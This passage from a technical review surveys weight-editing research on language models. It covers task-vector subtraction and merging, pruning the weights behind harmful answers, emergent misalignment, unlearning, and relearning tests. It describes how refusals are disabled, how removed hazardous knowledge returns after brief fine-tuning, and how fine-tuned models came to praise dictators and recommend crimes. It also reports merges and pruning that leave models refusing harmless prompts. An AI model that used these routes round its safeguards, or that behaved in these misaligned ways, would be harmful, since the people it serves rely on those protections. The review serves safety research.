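The third row has two control scores, one for each toxic vector. The "47% toxicity reduction" in the paper's abstract is a drop of 47 points on ToxiGen, or 59% of the original score. The improvement over plain subtraction is large on every measure. There is no clear winner between this method and Model Surgery, particularly since the Model Surgery figures come from that method's own paper.

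As the subtraction grew stronger, control scores fell fastest when the pool held only two chat models. The full pool gave the best balance. This fits the explanation, since a larger pool can show more of what the toxic vector shares with other training. The method therefore suits popular models, which have many fine-tuned versions, better than obscure ones.

### Choosing layers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, identified a similar problem but proposed a simpler fix. Most fine-tuned chat models start from a model that already follows instructions, and fine-tuning tends to strengthen instruction-following along with the new skill. Their method tries to avoid subtracting instruction-following by leaving out whole layers.

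Researchers compared the base version of Llama-3-8B with Meta's instruction-following version and an "uncensored" version fine-tuned to refuse less often. For each layer, they computed how the weights of the instruction-following and uncensored versions differed from those of the base model. If the two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more, they assumed the layer mainly affected instruction-following and excluded it. For the remaining layers, about 10% of the total, they took the difference between the uncensored and instruction-following versions and subtracted it from the model they wanted to make safer.

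The targets were five other Llama-3 models, adapted for Traditional Chinese, German, Japanese, Russian and Thai. Chen and colleagues asked each one 330 harmful questions in its own language and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They report that their method gave lower ratings than plain subtraction in every language, with little change on language benchmarks. The size of the improvement is less certain. They write that every rating fell below 2, but in the same sentence say the German rating fell from 3.60 to 2.57. They also used a λ of 1.0 for their own method and 0.8 for plain subtraction.

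The explanation for why so few layers are enough is also open to doubt. The change from the base model to the uncensored version is the sum of the instruction change and the uncensoring change. If uncensoring barely altered a layer, this sum will be almost identical to the instruction change alone, whatever that layer does. If the uncensoring change is at right angles to the instruction change, it has to be about a third as long to bring the similarity down to 0.95. So the rule may mostly discard layers that uncensoring hardly changed, and removing those would be expected to make little difference. The practical result still holds, since a small part of the vector produced most of the effect.

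This edit mainly removed the models' willingness to answer. A model that refuses gets a low harm rating even if it could have written the harmful answer. Ordinary language benchmarks also wouldn't show whether the edited models had begun to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Another approach looks for the individual weights that a behaviour depends on, without using a task vector. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues did this by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero.

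To choose the weights, they collected 412 harmful requests, with answers from a copy of the model whose refusals they had disabled. For each weight w they calculated

I = w × ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's error in reproducing the harmful answers and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes with w. Setting w to zero is an edit of −w, so the first-order estimate of its effect on L is −I. A strongly negative I therefore marks a weight that helps produce the harmful answers. From the top of this ranking they struck out every weight that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and they pruned the rest.

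Only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights were left to prune, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Orgad and colleagues tested three models, the largest with 32 billion weights. They used jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In one jailbreak, the tester writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In another, the tester prunes the weights responsible for refusal. Harmfulness scores dropped sharply under each jailbreak and under the two combined. Scores depend on how specific and usable the information is, so a model can't score highly just by agreeing to help.

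The controls are stronger than in most of this literature. Pruning a random set of weights of similar size, matched within each part of the network, did not reproduce the effect, nor did pruning the next-ranked weights. Orgad and colleagues also could not use the method to remove factual knowledge without wider damage. Its success with harmful answers therefore reflects how models store that behaviour, and doesn't carry over to every capability an editor might want to remove.

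Different kinds of harm relied on some of the same weights. When the examples used to rank weights were all about malware, pruning also reduced hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm. This helps an editor who can't list every harm in advance. But the pruned models also followed instructions less well and refused more often, even when asked for harmless financial advice.

Safety training seems to make the behaviour separable from general ability. For the same reduction in harm, pruning took away less general ability from safety-trained models than from their pre-trained versions. The separation developed gradually in OLMo 3, whose developers published copies from each stage of training. Before the stage that trains the model to prefer good answers over bad ones, most of the apparent separation was due to refusal and disappeared once refusal was removed. Orgad and colleagues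 acknowledge that more training of any kind might have had some of this effect.

The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was harmful. When a tester also disabled refusal, the models often answered such requests incoherently. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so most of the underlying knowledge had survived the pruning.

### Emergent misalignment

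Sometimes the behaviour to be removed was trained unintentionally. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad data goes on to behave badly in many other areas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original case, which Betley and colleagues published in 2025. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, a model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it. One suggestion is that the model inferred what kind of character it was supposed to be.

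A task vector named after insecure code may also change the model's character, so its name may not describe everything it does. This raises the question of whether an edit could remove the change in character but keep the ability to write insecure code.

Orgad and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment with pruning. They used three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. First they fine-tuned a model on one dataset and collected its bad answers to questions held back from training. Then they returned to the original model, pruned the weights that contributed most to those answers, and repeated the fine-tuning. The model still learned to give bad advice on the topic, but emergent misalignment fell in every case. In most cases, pruning the weights found with one dataset also reduced the misalignment caused by another.

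These weights are different from the ones behind harmful answers. Pruning the latter did not reduce emergent misalignment, and neither did pruning at random. A model can evidently behave badly in at least two ways that depend on different weights, so an edit's success in fixing one is no evidence about its effect on the other. Because the pruning came before the harmful fine-tuning, the result is evidence about preventing misalignment, but only weak evidence about repairing a model that is already misaligned.

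### Blocking a persona in activations and in weights

Nadaf looked for the character itself in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. In each of four subject areas, including medicine and code, Nadaf kept the four directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space that captured most of this difference. The four sets of directions overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would. Together they define what Nadaf calls a persona subspace, which existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

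Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking the subspace in one of two ways. The first deleted the subspace's directions from the model's activations throughout training. The second deleted them from the weight updates, so that training could not directly change the weights along those directions.

| Block during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers without the block | Misaligned answers with the block | Trained bad advice, without and with the block |
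|---|---|---|---|
| In the activations | 27.7% | 0.0% | 0.902 and 0.000 |
| In the weight updates | 26.7% | 26.6% | 0.902 and 0.819 |

The last column scores how reliably the model gave the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, with a maximum of 1. Deleting random directions from the activations left misalignment at 27.5%, so the effect was specific to the persona directions. The answers also stayed coherent, which rules out a collapse like the one gradient ascent caused in GPT-2. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations raised misalignment to as much as 45.4% without any fine-tuning.

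This comparison doesn't establish that activations are a better place to intervene than weights. The activation block also eliminated the narrow bad advice, so it may have left the model unable to learn to give bad advice of any kind, which would explain the absence of broad misalignment. Nadaf accepts that the experiment can't establish whether this happened. The two halves of the experiment also trained different parts of the network, seven types of weight matrix in one and two in the other, so each result is comparable only with its own control.

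The weight block may have failed because a change to one layer's weights alters what every later layer receives, and those later layers can then push the activations along the blocked directions themselves. In Nadaf's similar account, the model expresses the persona through these activation directions, but fine-tuning installs it through different directions in the weights.

Edits to the weights after fine-tuning did no better. Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models, and misalignment did not fall. The component made up only 0.3% of the total change. In another test, Nadaf deleted the persona directions from the weights and then added the persona to the activations in increasing doses. Misaligned tendencies appeared at the same dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the persona direction had re-formed inside the space that the edit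 was meant to clear.

These failures are compatible with the pruning results because the two studies chose what to remove in different ways. Orgad and colleagues picked weights by their estimated effect on the model's answers. Nadaf used directions taken from the activations, which overlapped with the weight directions behind misalignment about as little as random directions would. Nadaf also found a small set of weight directions where the harmful updates were concentrated. Blocking updates along these directions during training reduced a measure of the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, but the model also lost much of its ability to portray a bad character on request. Nobody has yet tried removing these directions from a model that is already misaligned.

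## Tests of whether a removed capability is gone

The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned gave far fewer harmful answers, but 30 harmful examples brought most of those answers back. The removal would have looked successful if the models had been tested only before and after pruning. A lower score on such a test can mean that the behaviour is rarer, that the knowledge behind it is harder to reach, or that the knowledge is absent.

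If the behaviour returns when a tester rewords the question, the edit has only made it rarer. If no wording brings it back but a little further training does, the knowledge was still in the weights but harder to reach. If the knowledge is gone, the edited model learns the subject as slowly as a model that never knew it.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes behavioural suppression and representation-level attenuation from true forgetting, which would make the model equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted data. None of the methods it reviews achieves true forgetting. The survey, like most of the evidence on recovery, mainly covers gradient-based unlearning, which trains a model further to suppress the unwanted material, and subtraction has been tested less.

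### Subtraction compared with retraining

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, set six criteria for a language model that has unlearned some text. The model should not reproduce the text word for word or answer questions about it, and nobody should be able to tell that the text was in its training data. The model should also stay useful on other material, and the unlearning method should still work when removals are large or repeated.

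They applied these criteria to BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, using models with 7 billion weights. For each collection, they fine-tuned one copy on everything and another on only the material to keep. The second copy, the retrained model, shows the result of a perfect removal. They then trained the first copy for ten more epochs (passes through the data) on the unwanted text, and subtracted the resulting change in weights, the task vector, once at full strength. The scores below measure overlap with the correct text, out of 100.

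| Model | News: word for word | News: questions | News: usefulness | Books: word for word | Books: questions | Books: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Task vector subtracted | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
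| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

After subtraction, the model could still recite Harry Potter nearly perfectly, and a statistical test for training data identified the news articles that were meant to be removed as easily as before. The paper's introduction calls task vectors especially effective at removing memorised text, but its results contradict this. For large and repeated removals, Lee and colleagues show results only for gradient ascent, a related method called NPO, and variants of the two. All of these became less useful as the removals grew or accumulated.

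Lee and colleagues tried only one strength of subtraction, so their test does not show the best the method can do. The vector may also have been very short, because a model that knows a book almost by heart makes few errors on it, which leaves further training little to correct. Ilharco and colleagues found that negation works poorly when fine-tuning adds little. The Who's Harry Potter method started from a copy with the same extra training, but it subtracted differences in next-word probabilities instead of weights, and its strength was adjustable. It brought word-for-word copying close to the level of the retrained model, so the extra training had evidently produced a usable signal.

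*Revisiting the Past* (2025) suggests that forgetting may also be weak because a vector computed from a model that has already learned the unwanted text mixes that text with everything else the model has learned. The paper instead computes the vector from a copy of the model that the developer saved before training it on the text.

Other findings on language models are mixed. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, concludes that negation suits broad tasks but can't remove individual facts or particular strings of words. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that fine-tuning a model and negating the change left some harmful knowledge in place. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that a refined form of subtraction beat training-based methods on the harder settings of TOFU, a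 benchmark of facts about invented authors. TOFU scores the model's answers, so the result doesn't show whether further training would bring the facts back.

Negation looked more successful in image classifiers. In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) removed groups of classes, such as trees, from networks pre-trained on other images. Accuracy on the removed classes fell to 2.3% on average, close to the retrained model's 0%. But test accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 80.5% after retraining.

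Tang and colleagues also measured how far apart the removed and retained classes were in the network's internal features. For trees, this distance differed from the retrained model's by 22% before negation and by 67% after it. Negation had made the outputs more like a retrained model's outputs, but the features less like that model's features. Tang and colleagues note that the measure doesn't show whether the removed information is still readable. They also warn against presenting any approximate method as a guarantee of deletion.

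### What relearning tests have found

In a careful relearning test, the tester divides the material the edit was meant to remove into two parts that share as little information as possible. The tester then briefly fine-tunes the edited model on one part and questions it about the other. The fine-tuning data doesn't contain the answers to the second part, so a sharp rise in accuracy on that part suggests that the answers were still in the weights.

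Brief training can raise a model's test score without restoring the removed capability. For example, it may improve general skills, such as choosing between listed answers. The best control is to give the same training to a model retrained without the removed content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains that, ideally, such a model would not recover that content from harmless data.

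Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a looser version of the test on Llama-2-7B in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*. They removed a biology topic about genes and traits, then trained the model on two neighbouring topics, heredity and classification. Before this training, most methods had lowered accuracy on the removed topic to below 0.4 (guessing would score 0.35). With those methods, accuracy on the removed topic rose above 0.45 after one epoch of training and reached about 0.5 after five.

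Some of that rise may be new learning, since heredity overlaps with genes and traits, and scores on subjects that nobody had removed also improved. Wu and colleagues' method held accuracy at 0.383. It deletes certain directions from the model's internal signals but leaves the original weights unchanged, so the result is better evidence that the capability is firmly blocked than that it is erased.

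The same experiments also showed that one removal can partly undo another. Gradient ascent on biology cut biology accuracy from 0.640 to 0.363. Removing chemistry then raised it to 0.411, and removing physics raised it to 0.447.

Two other studies kept the relearning material separate from the test questions. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed facts about celebrities from a Llama model with 3 billion weights and retrained it on a tenth of those facts. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, retrained it on 80% of the material and tested it on the other 20%.

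| Removed knowledge | Method | Before removal | After removal | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | Gradient ascent | 91.9% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Celebrities | NPO | 91.9% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Most resistant variant | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

NPO trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability than the original model did, while limiting how far the model drifts from the original. RMU pushes the model's internal signals for the unwanted material towards a random pattern. Relearning restored nearly all of the accuracy lost through RMU.

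Yang and colleagues also retrained their models on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the removed facts. Accuracy on the removed facts rose to between 14% and 33% for the standard methods on Llama, and to as much as 64% on a Qwen model. Guessing would score about 33%, so the lower figures are weak evidence of recovery, but the 64% is much harder to explain unless some of the knowledge survived.

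### When a damaged model passes the test

A model can also resist relearning because the removal damaged it. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027, first posted in 2025) compared twelve methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Earlier work had mostly used multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues also had the models write their own answers and counted how often they included the correct answer.

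The NPO and RMU models had similar multiple-choice scores. The original model's written answers contained the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 16% for the RMU model and 2% for the NPO model. The NPO model often produced strings of nonsense, so its lower figure did not mean cleaner forgetting. It was also much worse than the RMU model at following instructions and solving maths problems, a gap that a multiple-choice test of general knowledge had largely missed.

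Retraining on the removed material for 100 steps restored more of the capability than retraining on unrelated tasks for 250 steps. NPO and similar methods generally resisted retraining on the removed material better than RMU did, but RMU resisted retraining on unrelated tasks better than NPO on the multiple-choice measure. A developer who tests only one kind of retraining could therefore choose the wrong method. Fan and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreak prompts was more closely associated with resistance to retraining on the removed material, and they suggest that NPO's damage to the model's writing ability may explain some of its resistance to those prompts.

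Compressing a model can weaken a removal. Storing each weight in 4 bits, a common form of compression, raised an NPO-edited model's score on the Harry Potter questions from 2.1 to 30.3. However, in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, a model retrained without the books scored 28.9 on that measure, so the higher score alone doesn't prove that knowledge of the books came back. On the hazardous biology questions, compression made almost no difference.

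### Why recovery is easy

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in individual neurons by estimating how much each one raised or lowered the probability of a correct answer before and after unlearning. If a method had erased the knowledge, the neurons that supported the answer should have lost their influence. Most of that influence remained, but other neurons had begun to lower the answer's probability. Further training can weaken these inhibiting neurons and make the knowledge accessible again.

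Xiao and colleagues studied the model's internal signals. These vary a great deal along a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along many others, called minor components. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant ones, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Their theory gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along component k as roughly

1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

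where σ_k² is the amount of variation along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose cT is 3. A component with a variance of 1 then recovers by 95%, and one with a variance of 0.01 by only 3%. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear, so the formula is a guide to the pattern and not a precise forecast.

If this is right, a removal that targets the minor components should last longer. Making only that change to RMU lowered its score after relearning slightly, from 54.6% to 53.9%. The most resistant variant in the table started from a different method, which scored 55.8% after relearning. Adding an existing technique that filters dominant directions out of the training updates lowered that score to 37.2%, and also targeting the minor components lowered it to 31.6%. The results support avoiding dominant components, but most of the improvement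 came from the existing technique.

Yoon and colleagues studied which harmless training data restores a removed capability. In an earlier benchmark, data on the same topic as the removed capability had seemed more effective than other data, but some datasets were given more training steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, most of that advantage disappeared. In one test, meaningless filler text restored about as much Harry Potter knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

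Researchers made models forget the names of invented authors, then retrained them on one of two sets of questions. One set asked about the same authors' birthplaces, occupations and other details. The other asked for different authors' names, using the same sentence pattern as the forgotten material. The second set restored far more of the forgotten names, even though it contained none of them. The models had apparently learned to suppress a form of answer, and practice with that form removed the suppression. Rewriting the unwanted material in many sentence patterns before unlearning made recovery harder.

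### Whether the findings apply to subtraction

Neither these relearning experiments nor the benchmark of twelve methods tested a subtracted task vector, but there are good reasons to expect similar results. A task vector is the sum of many ordinary training updates, and the analysis by Xiao and colleagues suggests that such updates mostly affect dominant components. Subtracting the vector reverses the direction of the change but still affects the same part of the network. New training on similar material would then push the weights back along much the same line.

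The effect of pruning was easy to reverse, which is some indirect evidence that the effect of subtraction may be too, since both methods change weights without any training. The reversed answers in the digit experiment by Li and colleagues also showed that subtraction can leave usable information behind.

The explanation based on inhibiting neurons may not apply to subtraction. Gradient-based unlearning favors any change that suppresses the answer, including new inhibition. Subtraction doesn't search for such changes and might directly weaken the neurons that support the capability. This difference is a reason to run the test on subtracted models, but until someone does, it is safer to assume that the capability can return quickly.

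### When suppression is enough

A developer who keeps the weights private may not need erasure, because users can only send prompts and the developer can watch for suspicious ones, add filters or withdraw the model. Shankar and colleagues accept suppression as an adequate defence against ordinary attempts to extract copyrighted text, although a determined user may find prompts that get around it. Suppression offers less protection if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, which Yang and colleagues note exposes a closed model to retraining as well.

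Anyone can retrain or compress a copy of an open-weight model, and the developer can't monitor the changes or recall the files. Someone may even undo the removal by accident while adapting the model to harmless work. Shankar and colleagues therefore set true forgetting as the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge. In one experiment they describe, testers with full access to the model brought its accuracy on hazardous biology questions back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The testers didn't change any weights, so they can't have taught the model the answers.

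A removal that only slows recovery still has some value, because relearning takes data, skill and computing power. Even perfect erasure would not stop someone from teaching the model the subject again, but they would have to supply all the missing knowledge. Either kind of edit helps only if made before release, because people can keep using an unedited version that is already public.

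## Experiments that add a skill, and their cost to safety

The standard test of addition compares one merged model with the specialists whose task vectors went into it. Ilharco and colleagues divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by the specialist's accuracy on the same task and averaged the results, so 100% means the merged model matches the specialists' accuracy on average. On the eight image tasks from their removal experiments, models that combined two task vectors averaged 98.9%. The best model they built from all eight vectors reached 91.2%.

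A single model trained on all eight datasets together reached 99.4%, so the main advantage of addition is convenience. Joint training requires all the data in one place and another round of training for every new task, whereas anyone with eight finished models can add their vectors almost immediately. Small models also seem to lose more accuracy when vectors are added. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added eight vectors to a small CLIP model, it scored 71.4%, about four fifths of the roughly 90% that its specialist versions average.

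Ilharco and colleagues also tested addition on six versions of the text model T5 that other people had fine-tuned and published, for tasks such as summarising news and answering questions. They added the models' vectors in pairs. The merged models kept 96.7% of the fine-tuned models' performance on average, though results varied more than they had for images. One possible reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and which someone who downloads a finished model cannot control. In the image experiments, a high learning rate harmed merged models more than the fine-tuned models they were made from.

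### Addition in larger language models

Results with newer language models are weaker. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights and collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged two to twelve versions at a time and tested the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks. Of the six merging methods tested, only plain addition reliably beat the original model, generally by less than 1%. This study set a harder test than keeping each specialist's skill, because the merged model had to improve on average across a wide range of general questions.

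Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, measured how much of each skill survived merging. They fine-tuned several language models on eight tasks from GLUE, an older set of language tests, and merged all eight versions of each model. Most merging methods lost 10% to 25% of the separate versions' accuracy, but the losses varied greatly between tasks. When a Qwen model with 7 billion weights was merged by plain addition, its accuracy at judging the tone of film reviews fell from 96.0% to 94.4%, while its accuracy on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 78.9% to 22.5%. Guessing would score about 50% on the second test, so the merged model was probably applying a rule from another task.

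The same Qwen model's accuracy at spotting duplicate questions fell from 88.0% to 63.2% with each of the five merging methods. A model would get the same score by always answering "not a duplicate". Statistical tests on all the results confirmed that the losses depended mainly on the tasks involved and very little on the merging method.

He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion weights for five skills: mathematics, coding, following instructions, working in several languages, and safety. Merging worked better when the original model was stronger. But a model trained on all five skills together usually did better than a merged one, at least when the tasks did not conflict and had similar amounts of data.

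Even a very small amount of training can work better than adding vectors. An editor who adds nine vectors has only nine λs to adjust, and can only produce models that are some mixture of those vectors. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the merged model's weights directly on the data that editors normally use to choose λ. This beat the best λs they could find for all four merging methods they tested, and in the image experiments it did so even with one example per class.

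On a small CLIP model, the extra training raised accuracy by 9 to 20 percentage points. Yang and colleagues then isolated the part of the weight change that some choice of λs could have produced. That part alone changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Pure addition therefore makes most sense for an editor who has no suitable data or can't train the model. Merging still helps as a first step, since training from a merged model gave better results than training from the original one.

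### A vector for reasoning

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to transfer something more general than skill at a single task, the ability to work through a problem in steps. They built their vector from two public versions of the same Qwen2.5 model, both trained on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. One version had learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate written solutions. The other had learned by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reasoning vector is the difference between them:

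v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

The vector is v = τ_GRPO − τ_SFT, where τ_GRPO and τ_SFT are the two versions' task vectors from their shared starting point. The subtraction cancels any change that both kinds of training made to the weights, ideally including whatever the model learned about the particular maths problems. The remainder should be the contribution of reinforcement learning, but that may include more than reasoning. If one version writes longer answers or lays them out differently, the vector also contains that difference.

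The recipient was Qwen2.5-Instruct, the developer's general chat model, in versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. As with any task vector, the recipient needs the same architecture as the donors and, ideally, the same pre-trained starting point. It also needs the same tokenizer, which divides text into numbered pieces. Zbeeb and colleagues added the whole vector (λ = 1) and tested the result with and without the instruction "Think step by step".

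| Test | Model size | Unedited | Vector added | Vector and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 1.5 billion | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.5 billion | 54.9% | 57.1% | 59.2% |
| BigBenchHard (logic and other puzzles) | 1.5 billion | 6.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% |
| GSM8K | 7 billion | 55.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% |
| HumanEval | 7 billion | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| BigBenchHard | 7 billion | 27.3% | 28.2% | 28.7% |

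The paper's abstract gives gains of 4.9 points on GSM8K, 4.3 on HumanEval and 12.3 on BigBenchHard, which are the differences between the third and fifth columns for the smaller model. These gains combine the effect of the vector with that of the instruction "Think step by step", which is well known to improve a language model's answers without any edit. There is no result for the unedited model with that instruction, so the gains without the instruction, 2.6, 2.2 and 10.2 points, are a fairer measure of the vector's effect.

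The gain on BigBenchHard is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Three of the five puzzle types are multiple-choice, so guessing would score about 11% overall, but the unedited small model scored only 6.7%. It also scored 25.6% on a science test with four options per question, about what guessing would give. Models often score this low because the scoring program doesn't recognise the form of their answers. The vector may have fixed part of that problem instead of improving the model's logic. In the larger model, which started at 27.3%, the vector added 0.9 points.

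The other gains are small enough that chance could have affected them. Each result comes from a single run, and HumanEval has 164 problems, so its 4.3-point gain is about seven problems. More encouragingly, without the instruction, the vector raised scores by 2.6 to 3.7 points on three altered versions of GSM8K, which had harder numbers, distracting typos or shuffled sentences. A vector made from programming data also raised maths accuracy by 2.1 points, which is some evidence that the transferred skill is not limited to one subject.

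Zbeeb and colleagues rely most on subtraction. When they subtracted the vector from the small chat model, its GSM8K score fell to 33.4%. The edit damaged the model, but subtracting a random vector of the same length might have too, and unlike Ilharco and colleagues, they don't report testing one. The reasoning experiments also include no safety tests, so they can't show whether a model that gained a few points in maths became more willing to help with harmful requests.

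### How addition can weaken safety

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, had already found that merging a misaligned model with well-behaved ones can make the result unsafe. Hammoud also co-wrote *Reasoning Vectors*. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) reports that later studies found harmful answers can become much more common after a merge. It also examines merges that look safe until a tester adapts the prompts to them.

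A skill vector can weaken safety even if it comes from harmless data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a safety-trained chat model on maths problems, and the training happens to make it refuse less often. The maths vector then includes that change, and adding it to another chat model may make that model refuse less often too.

Averaging creates a second problem. If one model has had safety training and another has learned a skill without it, their average is

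θ_pre + ½τ_safety + ½τ_skill

The merged model contains only half of the safety vector. Nothing in the skill vector has to oppose safety for this to do harm.

Average scores can hide a loss of safety. He and colleagues treat safety as one of five skills and compare methods mainly by the average share of the specialists' performance that a merged model keeps. A model that matched the specialists on the other four skills but kept only half of the safety specialist's performance would still score 90%.

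### Merging two safety skills

Safety consists of several skills, and a merge can keep one and lose another. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a Google chat model with about 1 billion weights. They trained one, the grader, on about 9,000 examples to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and the other, the refuser, on 262,000 examples to turn down harmful requests, including jailbreaks. They then merged the two with equal weight, using four common methods.

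| Model | Harm grading accuracy | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grader | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

SLERP moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. These two models were so similar that the arc was almost straight, so SLERP's results match those of plain averaging. DARE-TIES deletes random entries from each vector, as DARE does, and then applies TIES.

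All four merged models kept most of the refuser's resistance to adversarial prompts but lost most of the grader's accuracy. They also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original. Testing only resistance to attacks would have missed both problems.

Guessing among four levels would give a grading score of about 25%, so poor judgement alone can't explain a score of 0.6%. The merged models were probably often giving no grade at all, rather than reversing their answers like the model in the digit experiment by Li and colleagues. The original model scored 0.3% before it was trained to produce grades. The merge clearly destroyed the grader's trained behaviour, but the merged models may still have been able to tell mild harm from severe harm.

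### Whether the larger vector prevails

Choudhary and colleagues blame the sizes of the two task vectors. In every layer, the refusal vector was 4 to 5 times as long as the grading vector. The vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not simply cancel each other.

With TIES, a vector's size could affect the result, because the method keeps only the larger change wherever two vectors change a weight in opposite directions. If the grading vector would raise a weight by 0.001 and the refusal vector would lower it by 0.004, the total is −0.003, so TIES discards the grading change. TIES kept the refusal vector's change in 73.5% of such conflicts.

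Plain averaging, by contrast, halves both vectors whatever their sizes, so the larger one doesn't displace any of the smaller one. Half of a long refusal vector may still be enough to produce refusals, while half of a short grading vector may be too little to produce grades. If so, grading would fail even without the refusal vector. Adding half of the grading vector alone to the original model would test this, but Choudhary and colleagues don't report doing so. The test is especially worthwhile because the study that Zhu and colleagues cite on merging failures traced the damage to what each vector does by itself.

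The refuser was also trained on about 29 times as much data as the grader. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the vector's size, Choudhary and colleagues trained a new refuser on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. Large weight changes (above 0.002) made up 0.002% of the new refuser's vector, down from 0.10% of the original's.

| Model, with matched data | Harm grading accuracy | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
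|---|---|---|---|
| New refuser | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Plain average and SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

With plain averaging, SLERP and TIES, grading was slightly worse than before, although it should have recovered if the data imbalance had been the whole explanation. Choudhary and colleagues see support for the size account in the DARE-TIES result, where grading rose to 20.0% and refusal dropped to 29.2%. But that grading score is below chance, and both refusal figures are almost the same as the original model's (28.7% and 92.9%). The merge seems to have erased the refusal training without recovering much of the grading.

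Another reason the rerun doesn't settle the cause is that the new refuser had a smaller vector but was also worse at refusing, so either difference could explain the changes. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a cleaner test in which the original refusal vector is shrunk to the length of the grading vector before merging. They also tried only equal weights, and giving the grading vector more weight might produce a better balance. The results come from one small model and one pair of skills, so it is hard to say how general the problem is.

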